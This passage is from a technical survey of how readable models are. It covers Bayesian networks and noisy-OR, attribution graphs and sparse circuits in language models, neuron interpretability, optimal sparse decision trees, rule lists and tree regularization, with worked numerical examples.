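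Several interviewees wanted something like Wikipedia, where a reader sees one article in detail and can follow links to others. This design suits open-ended exploration but shows little of the overall structure. One team of biologists kept that structure visible by placing their data on a familiar, standard chart of biochemical pathways. The chart always looks the same, whereas many layout programs rearrange the nodes every time they load a graph, so users have to find their way around again.

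Only two of the 19 interviewees mainly used results from knowledge graphs instead of building or analysing the graphs, so much of this evidence about ordinary users is second-hand. It is also about what people liked, and in other experiments people did not always perform best with what they liked.

### A vaccination that makes flu less likely

For a Bayesian network, finding the path between two nodes isn't enough to understand how one affects the other. Suppose the network with an arrow from "flu" to "fever" also has an arrow to "fever" from "tetanus vaccination yesterday", since vaccination can cause a fever too. Suppose 10% of patients have flu and, independently, 10% had the vaccination. Among 10,000 patients, the numbers might be:

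| Causes present | Patients | Chance of fever | Patients with fever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flu and vaccination | 100 | 94% | 94 |
| Flu only | 900 | 90% | 810 |
| Vaccination only | 900 | 43% | 387 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 5% | 405 |

Of the 1,696 patients with a fever, 904 have flu, so a doctor who knows only about the fever should put the chance of flu at 53%. If the doctor then learns that the patient was vaccinated, only the first and third rows matter. Those rows contain 481 patients with a fever, of whom 94 have flu, so the chance drops from 53% to 20%. If the patient wasn't vaccinated, the chance rises from 53% to 67%.

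The vaccination accounts for the fever, so the doctor has less reason to suspect flu. Researchers call this *explaining away*. The network has no arrow between flu and vaccination, and until the doctor knows about the fever, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. A reader who looks only at the arrows can easily miss that knowing about the fever connects the two.

The same drawing can also represent the opposite effect. Suppose two drugs cause a rash mainly when a patient takes both. If a patient has a rash, learning that they took the first drug makes it more likely that they took the second. The drawing would again have two arrows pointing to one node, and only the table of probabilities would show whether evidence for one cause makes the other more or less likely.

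### Ten causes and 1,024 rows

The fever table has four rows because two yes-or-no causes can combine in four ways. A node with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows. Ten possible causes of fever would therefore require 1,024 rows, although the drawing would have only 11 nodes and ten arrows. Twenty causes would require more than a million rows.

The rows are also hard to fill in. If each of ten causes is independently present in 10% of patients, about 35% of patients have none of the causes and fall in a single row. More than 600 of the rows describe patients with at least five causes, but only about 16 in 10,000 patients would fall into these rows combined. A doctor asked to estimate the numbers would also have little experience of such patients.

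The *noisy-OR* model avoids most of this work by assuming that each cause acts separately. A cause that is present has a fixed chance of producing the effect, whatever else is present, and the effect fails to appear only if every cause fails to produce it. A background cause stands for everything the network leaves out. With *b* as the chance that the background cause produces the effect, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on as the chances for the causes present:

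chance of the effect = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...

Ten causes then require only 11 numbers, one for each cause and one for the background. The fever table follows this pattern, with 5% for the background, 40% for vaccination and about 89.5% for flu. A vaccinated patient without flu avoids a fever with probability 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which gives the 43% in the table. If the patient also has flu, the probability of avoiding a fever is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.105, or about 0.06, which gives 94%.

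These numbers are easier to read than a full table because each has its own meaning. The model also makes the direction of explaining away predictable. If a patient has a fever, evidence for one of several otherwise unrelated causes always lowers the chance of the others, but if the patient has no fever, evidence for one cause doesn't change the chance of the others.

But the assumption is sometimes false. Noisy-OR can't represent the two drugs that cause a rash mainly in combination, or a painkiller that prevents the fever that flu would have caused. Using it in such cases produces a short, clear model that gives wrong answers.

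Noisy-OR also doesn't reduce the number of paths through a network. Suppose evidence at one node can reach another through five layers of three nodes, with every node in a layer linked to every node in the next. This network has 17 nodes and 42 links, but 243 paths from one end to the other. A reader can't work out the effect of each path and add up the results, because the paths share nodes and the sum would include the same influence repeatedly.

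Computers avoid listing the paths by combining groups of nodes into larger tables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all of them. Even a quick calculation may use intermediate tables that cover combinations such as fever, age and three unrelated test results. A record of the calculation would therefore be a poor explanation, whereas a clerk can at least read out the tests on a path through the loan tree.

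### A medical network with 448 nodes

CPCS, a network derived from a medical knowledge base for simulating patients, is still hard to read even though a form of noisy-OR greatly reduces the numbers it needs. In 1994, Malcolm Pradhan and colleagues described a version with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. Full tables would have required about 134 million numbers. The researchers needed only about 8,000 because they used noisy-MAX, which extends noisy-OR to nodes with more than two values, such as "absent", "mild" and "severe".

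One person could read 8,000 numbers in about three working days, at ten seconds each, but seeing how they fit together is much harder. CPCS has about two arrows per node. In Yoghourdjian's study, most answers about graphs of that density were already wrong or "unsure" at 100 nodes.

Pradhan and colleagues therefore built a viewer, Netview, that displays part of the network at a time. When it hides some of a node's causes, it adjusts the background cause to make up for them. In the fever example, hiding the vaccination would raise the background chance of fever from 5% to 8.8%, the overall rate among patients without flu. A doctor using the smaller network would still get 53% for a patient with a fever. An ordinary ego network would omit the hidden cause and give 67%. But a doctor couldn't enter the vaccination in Netview's smaller network, so it can't show the drop to 20%.

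INSITE, a program by Jaap Suermondt, explains a particular answer from any Bayesian network by working out which findings influenced it most and which paths carried that influence. In 1993 Suermondt and Cooper tested it on people diagnosing problems in anaesthesia. Those who saw its explanations were more accurate, more confident and more critical of the network than those who used the same network without them. By contrast, people who saw the workings of the flat-price models were worse at noticing mistakes. INSITE's users may have done better because they saw a selection of reasons relevant to the case, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

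Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel proposed two other methods in 1990. One describes the most likely scenarios that fit the evidence. For a vaccinated patient with a fever, these are a reaction to the vaccination without flu (80%) and a reaction with flu (20%). The scenarios become less informative as networks grow, because each has to specify the states of more nodes. If 30 nodes are unknown and each independently has a 90% chance of being in its most likely state, the most likely scenario has a probability of only about 4%.

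Their other method ignores the exact numbers and traces whether each piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in the next node. The result is easy to put into words, for example "the fever makes flu more likely". But if one path raises the final probability and another lowers it, the method can't determine which effect is stronger. Such conflicts are more common in larger networks because they have more paths.

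### Cycorp's objection

Parisi and Hart (2020) argue in *Bayesian Networks Are Not the Solution to Opening Machine Learning's Black Box* that Bayesian networks are untenable at the scale of a business. The paper comes from Cycorp, which sells Cyc as an alternative, so it is partly an advertisement. They do accept that Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks and work well when they are small.

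The objection about scale is that a node's table grows exponentially with the number of its parents. In the paper's example, a network of six yes-or-no nodes predicts whether a customer will be interested in a product that a friend has bought. Parisi and Hart count five parents for the last node, so its table has 32 rows. They acknowledge that there are ways to prevent exponential growth but say none would work here. They are probably right about noisy-OR, since a friend's interest matters mainly if the two people have similar tastes. But their description of the links suggests that only two of the five nodes point directly to the last one, in which case its table needs only four rows.

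They miscalculate the table size in their larger example, a node with 100 possible values and two parents, one with 200 values and one with 300. They give the size as 100 to the power of 60,000, but the parents can combine in 200 × 300 = 60,000 ways and each combination needs 100 probabilities, so the table has six million entries. That is too many for anyone to read, but a computer can store them easily. Defenders of Bayesian networks can also point to CPCS, where a simplifying assumption reduced the number of probabilities needed by a factor of about 16,000.

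The paper's stronger objection is about what the arrows mean. An arrow in a Bayesian network may represent a cause, a definition or a mere correlation, and the calculation treats them all alike. For example, a woman in hospital is more likely than average to have a newborn baby, but neither fact causes the other, because giving birth explains both. If a program learned the arrows from data, a reader may have no way to find out why a particular arrow is there. If somebody does know the reason, writing it beside the arrow would help, as it would have helped MYCIN's readers.

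Parisi and Hart present Cyc's step-by-step arguments as the better kind of explanation. Their main example, about whether tired lifeguards have trouble doing their job, has two steps. They also mention that Cyc's explanations commonly have a few thousand steps, and at ten seconds a step, 2,500 steps would take about seven hours to read.

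## Circuit graphs extracted from neural networks

Unlike the nodes of a medical network such as CPCS, the numbers inside a neural network have no names. To read such a network, researchers look for internal components that mean something and work out how they affect each other. The result is a *circuit graph*, which shows the components that produce the network's behaviour and the effects between them. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These networks are so large that even a graph of how one of them produced a single word can be too big to read.

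### From a network to a graph

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing *attribution graphs*, which are circuit graphs that each cover a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. One of the prompts it studies is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

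The researchers first replace the neurons, because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. They train a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' combined output with only a few features active at once. For Haiku they used 30 million features. A person can label a feature, for example as "Texas", by reading texts that activate it. The features don't reproduce the neurons' output exactly. In a smaller research model, replacing the neurons with the best set of features gave the same next token only about half the time on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The graph for a prompt therefore includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference.

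The second step is to calculate how the features affect each other on the chosen prompt. The strength of a link is the activity of the first feature times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. If "Dallas" has an activity of 4 and its link to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "Texas". On average, 235 features are active per token in Haiku, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 active features, and even a prompt this short can have millions of links.

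A program then prunes the graph, working back from the answer. It turns each node's incoming links into shares that add up to 100%. If "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets half of its input from "Dallas", then "Dallas" has 30% of the influence on "say Austin" through this path. The program adds up the influence along all paths and by default keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500, and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

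Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that asks for an acronym to show the effect of stricter pruning. Their completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features account for.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Yoghourdjian's participants mostly failed to find a path in far smaller graphs, although Anthropic's researchers can highlight links with software.

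The last step is to group related nodes by hand into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers put the three in one box because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has only a few boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that skips "Texas".

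The graph describes the replacement features, so the researchers test it on the original network. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The step through Texas is therefore part of how the model gets its answer.

### Hours of work for one prompt

Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took two hours, each success would take about eight hours of work on average.

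The finished diagrams also explain less than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that recognise a maths problem, and they chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes account for. The 20% loss applies to the pruned graph, which has hundreds of nodes, and not to the diagram that people read.

Some gaps are hard to fill without making the graph bigger. The method takes the network's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words it draws on at each point, as given, so the graph does not explain them. Asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct answer led to the choice, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*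 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs a few months later. But attention depends on pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Inactive features cause similar trouble. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about something familiar. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph normally shows only active features. Including all the inactive ones would add millions of nodes.

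Using more features makes the copy more accurate, but each feature then tends to be more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A person would call "say 'during'" one step, but it was spread over many features, each for particular contexts. People therefore have to build the supernodes, and they may have to build them differently for the next prompt.

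An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it is more like a single path through a decision tree than the whole tree. Reading the whole network would mean considering 30 million features, about as many as Cyc has assertions, and about 450 trillion pairs of features that might affect each other.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for links that hold across all prompts, but found most of them hard to understand. Many of the strongest links join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The researchers had more success when they kept only the features active on two-digit addition, which still left 2,931 in their small model. For 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the sum along one path, works out the last digit along another, and combines the two. Addition is unusually easy to study because a researcher can check a feature on every possible sum. When the team relied only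 on example texts, they mislabelled several features, for instance mistaking one that detects 6 + 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

### Training a network with few connections

Another approach is to train the network so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

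To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, a program removed as much of the network as it could while keeping the error below a set limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" network that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention step copies the kind to the end of the text. The network performs the task nearly as well when everything else is removed, and much worse when only these nodes are removed.

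A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close such lists with too few brackets, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure from a circuit is a demanding test of its readability.

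The researchers picked three tasks that looked simple, and each circuit still took about a day to interpret. The bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four links when drawn, but its components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simple account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task to start from.

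Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most advanced models. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But the researchers have not been able to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even if everything went well, they expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce "extremely large and complicated circuits", and they acknowledge that some of it may have no simple description.

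*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. Explaining single weights makes the parts even clearer, but a model with tens of millions of nonzero weights would need millions of explanations.

### Are neurons readable already?

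Features and sparse training both work around neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 several groups argued that such neurons are much rarer than researchers had believed. If they are right, researchers could draw circuit graphs from the network's own neurons instead of from an imperfect copy of the network.

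*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from a popular extraction method do. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job.

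One reason for the change is that researchers now also look at what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two concepts that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each is readable, but no single neuron holds the fact.

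In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description would often be enough. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

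The remaining 7.8% is still 320 neurons per layer for every token, so a 20-token sentence in a 40-layer network would involve 256,000 neuron activations. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, leaving more for a person to read.

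In Lipton's terms, the work on neurons is good evidence for decomposability but much weaker evidence for simulatability. MYCIN's rules were in plain language from the start, and readers still couldn't see the strategy behind them. Someone who knows that a neuron promotes "John" also has to know which other neurons are active with it, how strongly, and whether a later layer cancels its effect. Clear neurons make a researcher less likely to misread each node, but they don't reduce the number of nodes the researcher has to combine.

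### Letting a language model draw the boxes

When a circuit graph has too many nodes for people to read, researchers can use AI to help interpret it. *ADAG* (2026), by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons by which input words drive them and which outputs they promote, then uses a language model to describe each group.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. A language model describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges groups that mean the same thing. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. Patel and colleagues estimate that the work takes one to two hours by hand.

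They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped. Another language model was given a group's description and ten features, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 67% of the time for the groups made by people and at least 81% of the time for the automatic ones. This shows that the groups are coherent, at least to a language model, but the test didn't measure whether a person who reads the boxes can predict what the network will do.

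The evidence is stronger for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, such as the separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of a sum. The program uses only the descriptions of features, not the links between features, so it can't distinguish features that have similar descriptions but different functions.

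Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for interesting graphs. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, and looked at the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, features about rivers were active before the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. Doing the grouping alone by hand would have taken between six months and a year of full-time work. But because they looked at only 1% of the graphs, they would have missed any fault that appeared only in graphs with lower ratings.

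Full understanding is also no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that over the past year the team had moved from breaking whole networks into components towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviour. Lindsey says urgent safety needs were one reason for the shift. Someone investigating a single incident can also start from a specific question, and so has far less of the network to read.

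## Learning small models on purpose

The models described so far are hard to read mainly because they are large. When a program learns a model from data, its users can ask for a small one. The small model may be less accurate, and researchers disagree about how often that happens and how much accuracy is lost.

### Cutting back a large tree

Pruning often removes too few branches, but some trees have many that can be removed without reducing accuracy. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained trees on 21 datasets, allowing each test to have more than two outcomes. In one version, they deleted every branch that no training case had used. The average tree shrank from 60.7 leaves to 22.9, and its accuracy stayed the same.

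But pruning doesn't change the tests at the top of the tree. If a greedy program chose a poor first test, every pruned version still starts with it, unless pruning reduces the tree to one leaf. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to a 2003 method that finds the best pruned version of a greedy tree. A better small tree may exist that isn't part of the large one.

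### A price for each leaf

Lin and colleagues' program, GOSDT, searches among all possible trees for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = error rate + λ × number of leaves

The user sets λ (lambda), which is the price of a leaf. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans and is choosing between two trees:

| Tree | Errors | Cost if λ = 0.001 | Cost if λ = 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 leaves | 80 | 0.080 + 0.031 = 0.111 | 0.080 + 0.0155 = 0.0955 |
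| 7 leaves | 95 | 0.095 + 0.007 = 0.102 | 0.095 + 0.0035 = 0.0985 |

The small tree scores better at the higher λ and the large tree at the lower one. With 1,000 cases, a λ of 0.001 means that each extra leaf must prevent at least one error to offset its penalty. The large tree has 24 more leaves and makes 15 fewer errors, or 0.625 fewer per extra leaf, so the better choice changes at λ = 0.000625.

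The bank can't work out the right λ from the data. Somebody has to decide how many wrong loan decisions to accept in exchange for a shorter tree, and the formula at least makes that choice explicit.

A search of this kind can find much smaller trees than a greedy program does. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, shows two trees for a standard test dataset called Monk 2. The greedy program CART produced a tree with 16 leaves. GOSDT produced one with nine, which the survey describes as optimal for the chosen balance between accuracy and size.

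### How the search skips most trees

Even a modest dataset allows too many trees to build and compare one by one. GOSDT avoids building most of them by calculating the lowest loss that an unfinished tree could reach.

Suppose λ is 0.001 and the best tree so far has seven leaves and a total of 0.102, which is its error rate plus λ for each leaf. The program next considers trees that first check for missed payments and immediately refuse everyone who has missed one. If that refusal is wrong for 101 of the 1,000 customers, those errors remain however the tree divides the other customers. The finished tree also has at least two leaves, so its total is at least 0.101 + 0.002 = 0.103. Because this is more than 0.102, the program can discard every tree that begins this way, whatever its size, without examining it.

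Several other shortcuts follow from the same formula:

- A tree with 102 leaves costs at least 0.102 even if it makes no errors, so the program never needs to consider one that large.
- If a leaf makes only one error, splitting it can't lower the cost, because the extra leaf costs as much as the error.
- If three customers have identical records and only two of them repaid, every tree gets at least one of the three wrong. The program can count these unavoidable errors in advance.

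GOSDT also reuses its results. Customers who have missed a payment and earn less than 30,000 form the same group whichever of the two questions comes first. The program works out the best way to divide that group the first time it appears, then uses the same answer whenever the group appears again.

When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree has a lower cost on the training data. If the user stops it early, it reports how far the best tree found could be from the optimum. Neither result guarantees that the tree will do well on new customers, although small trees are less able to fit chance patterns.

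### Where the search becomes too slow

In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), Hu, Rudin and Seltzer presented what they describe as the first practical algorithm for finding optimal trees when every input is yes-or-no. Such searches still take a lot of computation. With *k* possible tests and a tree up to *d* tests deep, an exact search may have to solve on the order of (2*k*)ᵈ smaller problems, which is 64,000 for 20 tests and a depth of three, and 320 billion for 100 tests and a depth of five.

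A numerical input can add many possible tests to a tree. If 1,000 customers all have different incomes, there are 999 places to divide them by income alone. Programs therefore often consider only some thresholds, which can reduce accuracy. One common shortcut skips thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead uses a larger, boosted model to select thresholds likely to matter. On data about reoffending and credit, this made GOSDT faster than a commercial program for optimal trees, with similar accuracy on new cases.

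In 2021, the survey put the practical limit for a search of about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs. Newer programs are faster, but the search still grows in the same way. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) gave their program an hour per run on 24 datasets. With ordinary tests, every run at a depth of three proved that its tree was the best possible with the thresholds considered, but only 37% of runs did so at a depth of six.

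Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, save time by searching thoroughly only where it matters most. They found that greedy choices near the root do the most damage, while those near the leaves are usually almost as good as the best ones. For a tree five tests deep, their program SPLIT works as follows:

1. It searches all combinations of tests for the top two levels, assuming that a greedy program will fill in the rest.
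2. It keeps the best top part.
3. It replaces each greedy lower part with the best small subtree for the cases that reach it.

On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT was almost as accurate as exact search. They also cite earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to ten points less accurate on some datasets.

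Park and colleagues found results less favourable to SPLIT. They limited all trees to a depth of four and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two outcomes. SPLIT's trees averaged 6.1 leaves and scored 0.790, while CART's averaged 10.3 leaves and scored 0.822.

The choice of measure may explain part of this. If 70% of borrowers repay, a "tree" that approves everyone has an error rate of 30%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A program that minimises plain errors plus a penalty for each leaf may produce something close to that tree. On one of Park's credit datasets, SPLIT scored just 0.515. GOSDT can minimise balanced errors instead, so users can avoid this problem if they notice it.

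*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, another outside check, reports a benchmark in which GOSDT's trees were much smaller and slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and took about 100 times as long to train.

### Fewer leaves, harder questions

A tree can also have fewer leaves if each test makes a more complex distinction. Each test in Upadhya and Cohen's trees uses only one input but can divide that input's range in several places. For example, a single test could separate applicants who are under 25 or over 70 from everyone else.

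Sometimes this only moves the complexity from the tree's structure into its tests. If the bank refuses everyone in those two age groups and approves everyone else, an ordinary tree needs two tests and three leaves. The new one needs one test and two leaves, but the reader still has to take in both age limits.

But suppose the bank approves everyone between 25 and 70 and sends the others through the loan tree with five leaves. An ordinary tree needs one copy of the loan tree for applicants under 25 and another for those over 70, which makes 11 leaves with the one for approval. A tree that tests both age limits in one question needs only one copy and has six leaves. The richer question makes the model simpler because it removes a repetition like the one in the tree for pairs of documents.

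Upadhya and Cohen's program penalizes each test and each point at which a test divides its range. The user can also cap the number of these points per test. Without a penalty on the complexity of individual tests, a program could keep the number of leaves low by using tests that nobody can follow. In a tree converted from a neural network, for instance, one test may combine hundreds of inputs.

Upadhya and Cohen's trees were right on 90.6% of new cases on average, compared with 87.6% for CART, but most of the improvement seems to come from the better search. On the training data, at a depth of three, CART reached 79.6%, while their program reached 83.6% with ordinary tests and 84.1% when a test could divide its range in up to three places. A user who finds the more complex tests confusing could do without them and lose very little accuracy.

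Park and colleagues' tests also divide an input at several points, but each range gets its own branch. This shortens the paths but makes the tree larger. Their trees averaged 2.95 tests per case and 20.6 leaves, compared with 3.42 tests and 10.3 leaves for CART, and their balanced accuracy was one point higher. A clerk explaining one refusal would have slightly less to say, but someone comparing every pair of leaves for faults would have about 210 pairs to check instead of 45. Park and colleagues recommend their method only where short paths matter more than a small tree. Neither they nor Upadhya and Cohen tested whether people find the new trees easier to use.

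### Rule lists and scoring systems

In a rule list, the first rule that fits decides the case. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list in much the same way as GOSDT searches for trees, produced this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
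3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The two were similarly accurate, although COMPAS can use more than 130 factors. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid measured COMPAS's accuracy at about 65% on data from the same county, so both models are wrong about one time in three.

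Anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, and can object. People judged by COMPAS can't examine its formula, which is a trade secret. Rudin adds that companies have little reason to offer such a list, since they couldn't keep charging for each prediction. But comparing the list with COMPAS is a weak test of simple models against complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin suspects that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

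A scoring system adds up small whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors have long used scores that experts devised by hand. CHADS₂, for patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A higher total means a greater risk of stroke. Programs can also learn the points from data, with a penalty for each input they use.

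Scoring systems can represent counts much more simply than decision trees can. The neuron that computed the committee vote was in effect a scoring system, with one point per yes vote. Like that neuron, a scoring system of this kind can't reproduce the loan tree.

### Compressing a forest

A program can train a large, accurate model and then look for a small one that imitates it, instead of learning the small model directly from the data. Researchers call a single tree that replaces a whole forest a *born-again tree*. In 2020, Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed how to find the smallest tree that gives the same answer as a forest for every possible input, and is therefore just as accurate.

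But the smallest exact copy can still be enormous. A forest of 21 trees can reproduce the majority vote of a 21-member committee with only 42 leaves. Each tree tests a different member's vote and outputs "passed" or "rejected", and the forest returns the majority answer. A single tree that always gives the same answer as the forest needs at least 705,432 leaves. An exact copy will be readable only if the forest computes something simple, and otherwise a readable copy has to be approximate.

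*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) gives a reason to skip the large model. Zhang used data from an experiment with 176,961 households, in which a shop mailed a $10 discount to households chosen at random, and looked for the most profitable three-condition rule for deciding who should get the discount. Zhang tried learning the rule directly from the data, and also training a complex model first and then finding the simple rule closest to it.

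The direct approach has an advantage in principle because it aims for the most profitable of all rules with three conditions. The imitation is one of those rules, so it can't be more profitable than the best one. Zhang's data confirmed this. Learning directly could still do worse in practice if a program has too little data or searches badly.

The best simple rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less profit per customer than the best complex model. It earned 38 cents more per customer than sending the discount to everyone, which is about 62% of the complex model's gain over that policy.

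Zhang chose short rules so that an employee could state the whole policy to a customer in one sentence. The winning rule selects people who spent a lot at Christmas and not in spring, or who spent little in the previous year's holiday promotion. Even this short rule mixes "and" with "or", so a listener could group the conditions wrongly.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

An ordinary neural network has no reason to behave like a small tree, so a tree that imitates it well may be very large. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore changed how the network learns. Their method, *tree regularization*, adds a penalty during training:

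1. Fit a decision tree to the network's current answers.
2. Count how many tests the tree needs per case, on average.
3. Penalise the network in proportion to that number, so that it learns to behave like a tree with shorter paths.

A network learns by making small changes to its weights in the direction that improves the result. Fitting a tree doesn't provide that direction, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the tree's path length from the first network's weights.

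They tested the method on medical records and speech. One task used hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. When the imitating trees had average paths of 2 to 10 tests, the network's AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with ordinary penalties. But when the network reached an AUC of 0.88 in predicting who would need a ventilator, the tree imitating it needed 60 tests per prediction on average. Combining the network with a simpler statistical model reduced this to 28.

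A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying, and some with organ failure a low risk. The researchers therefore suspected that the data left out something important. They could not have learned this from a list of influential inputs.

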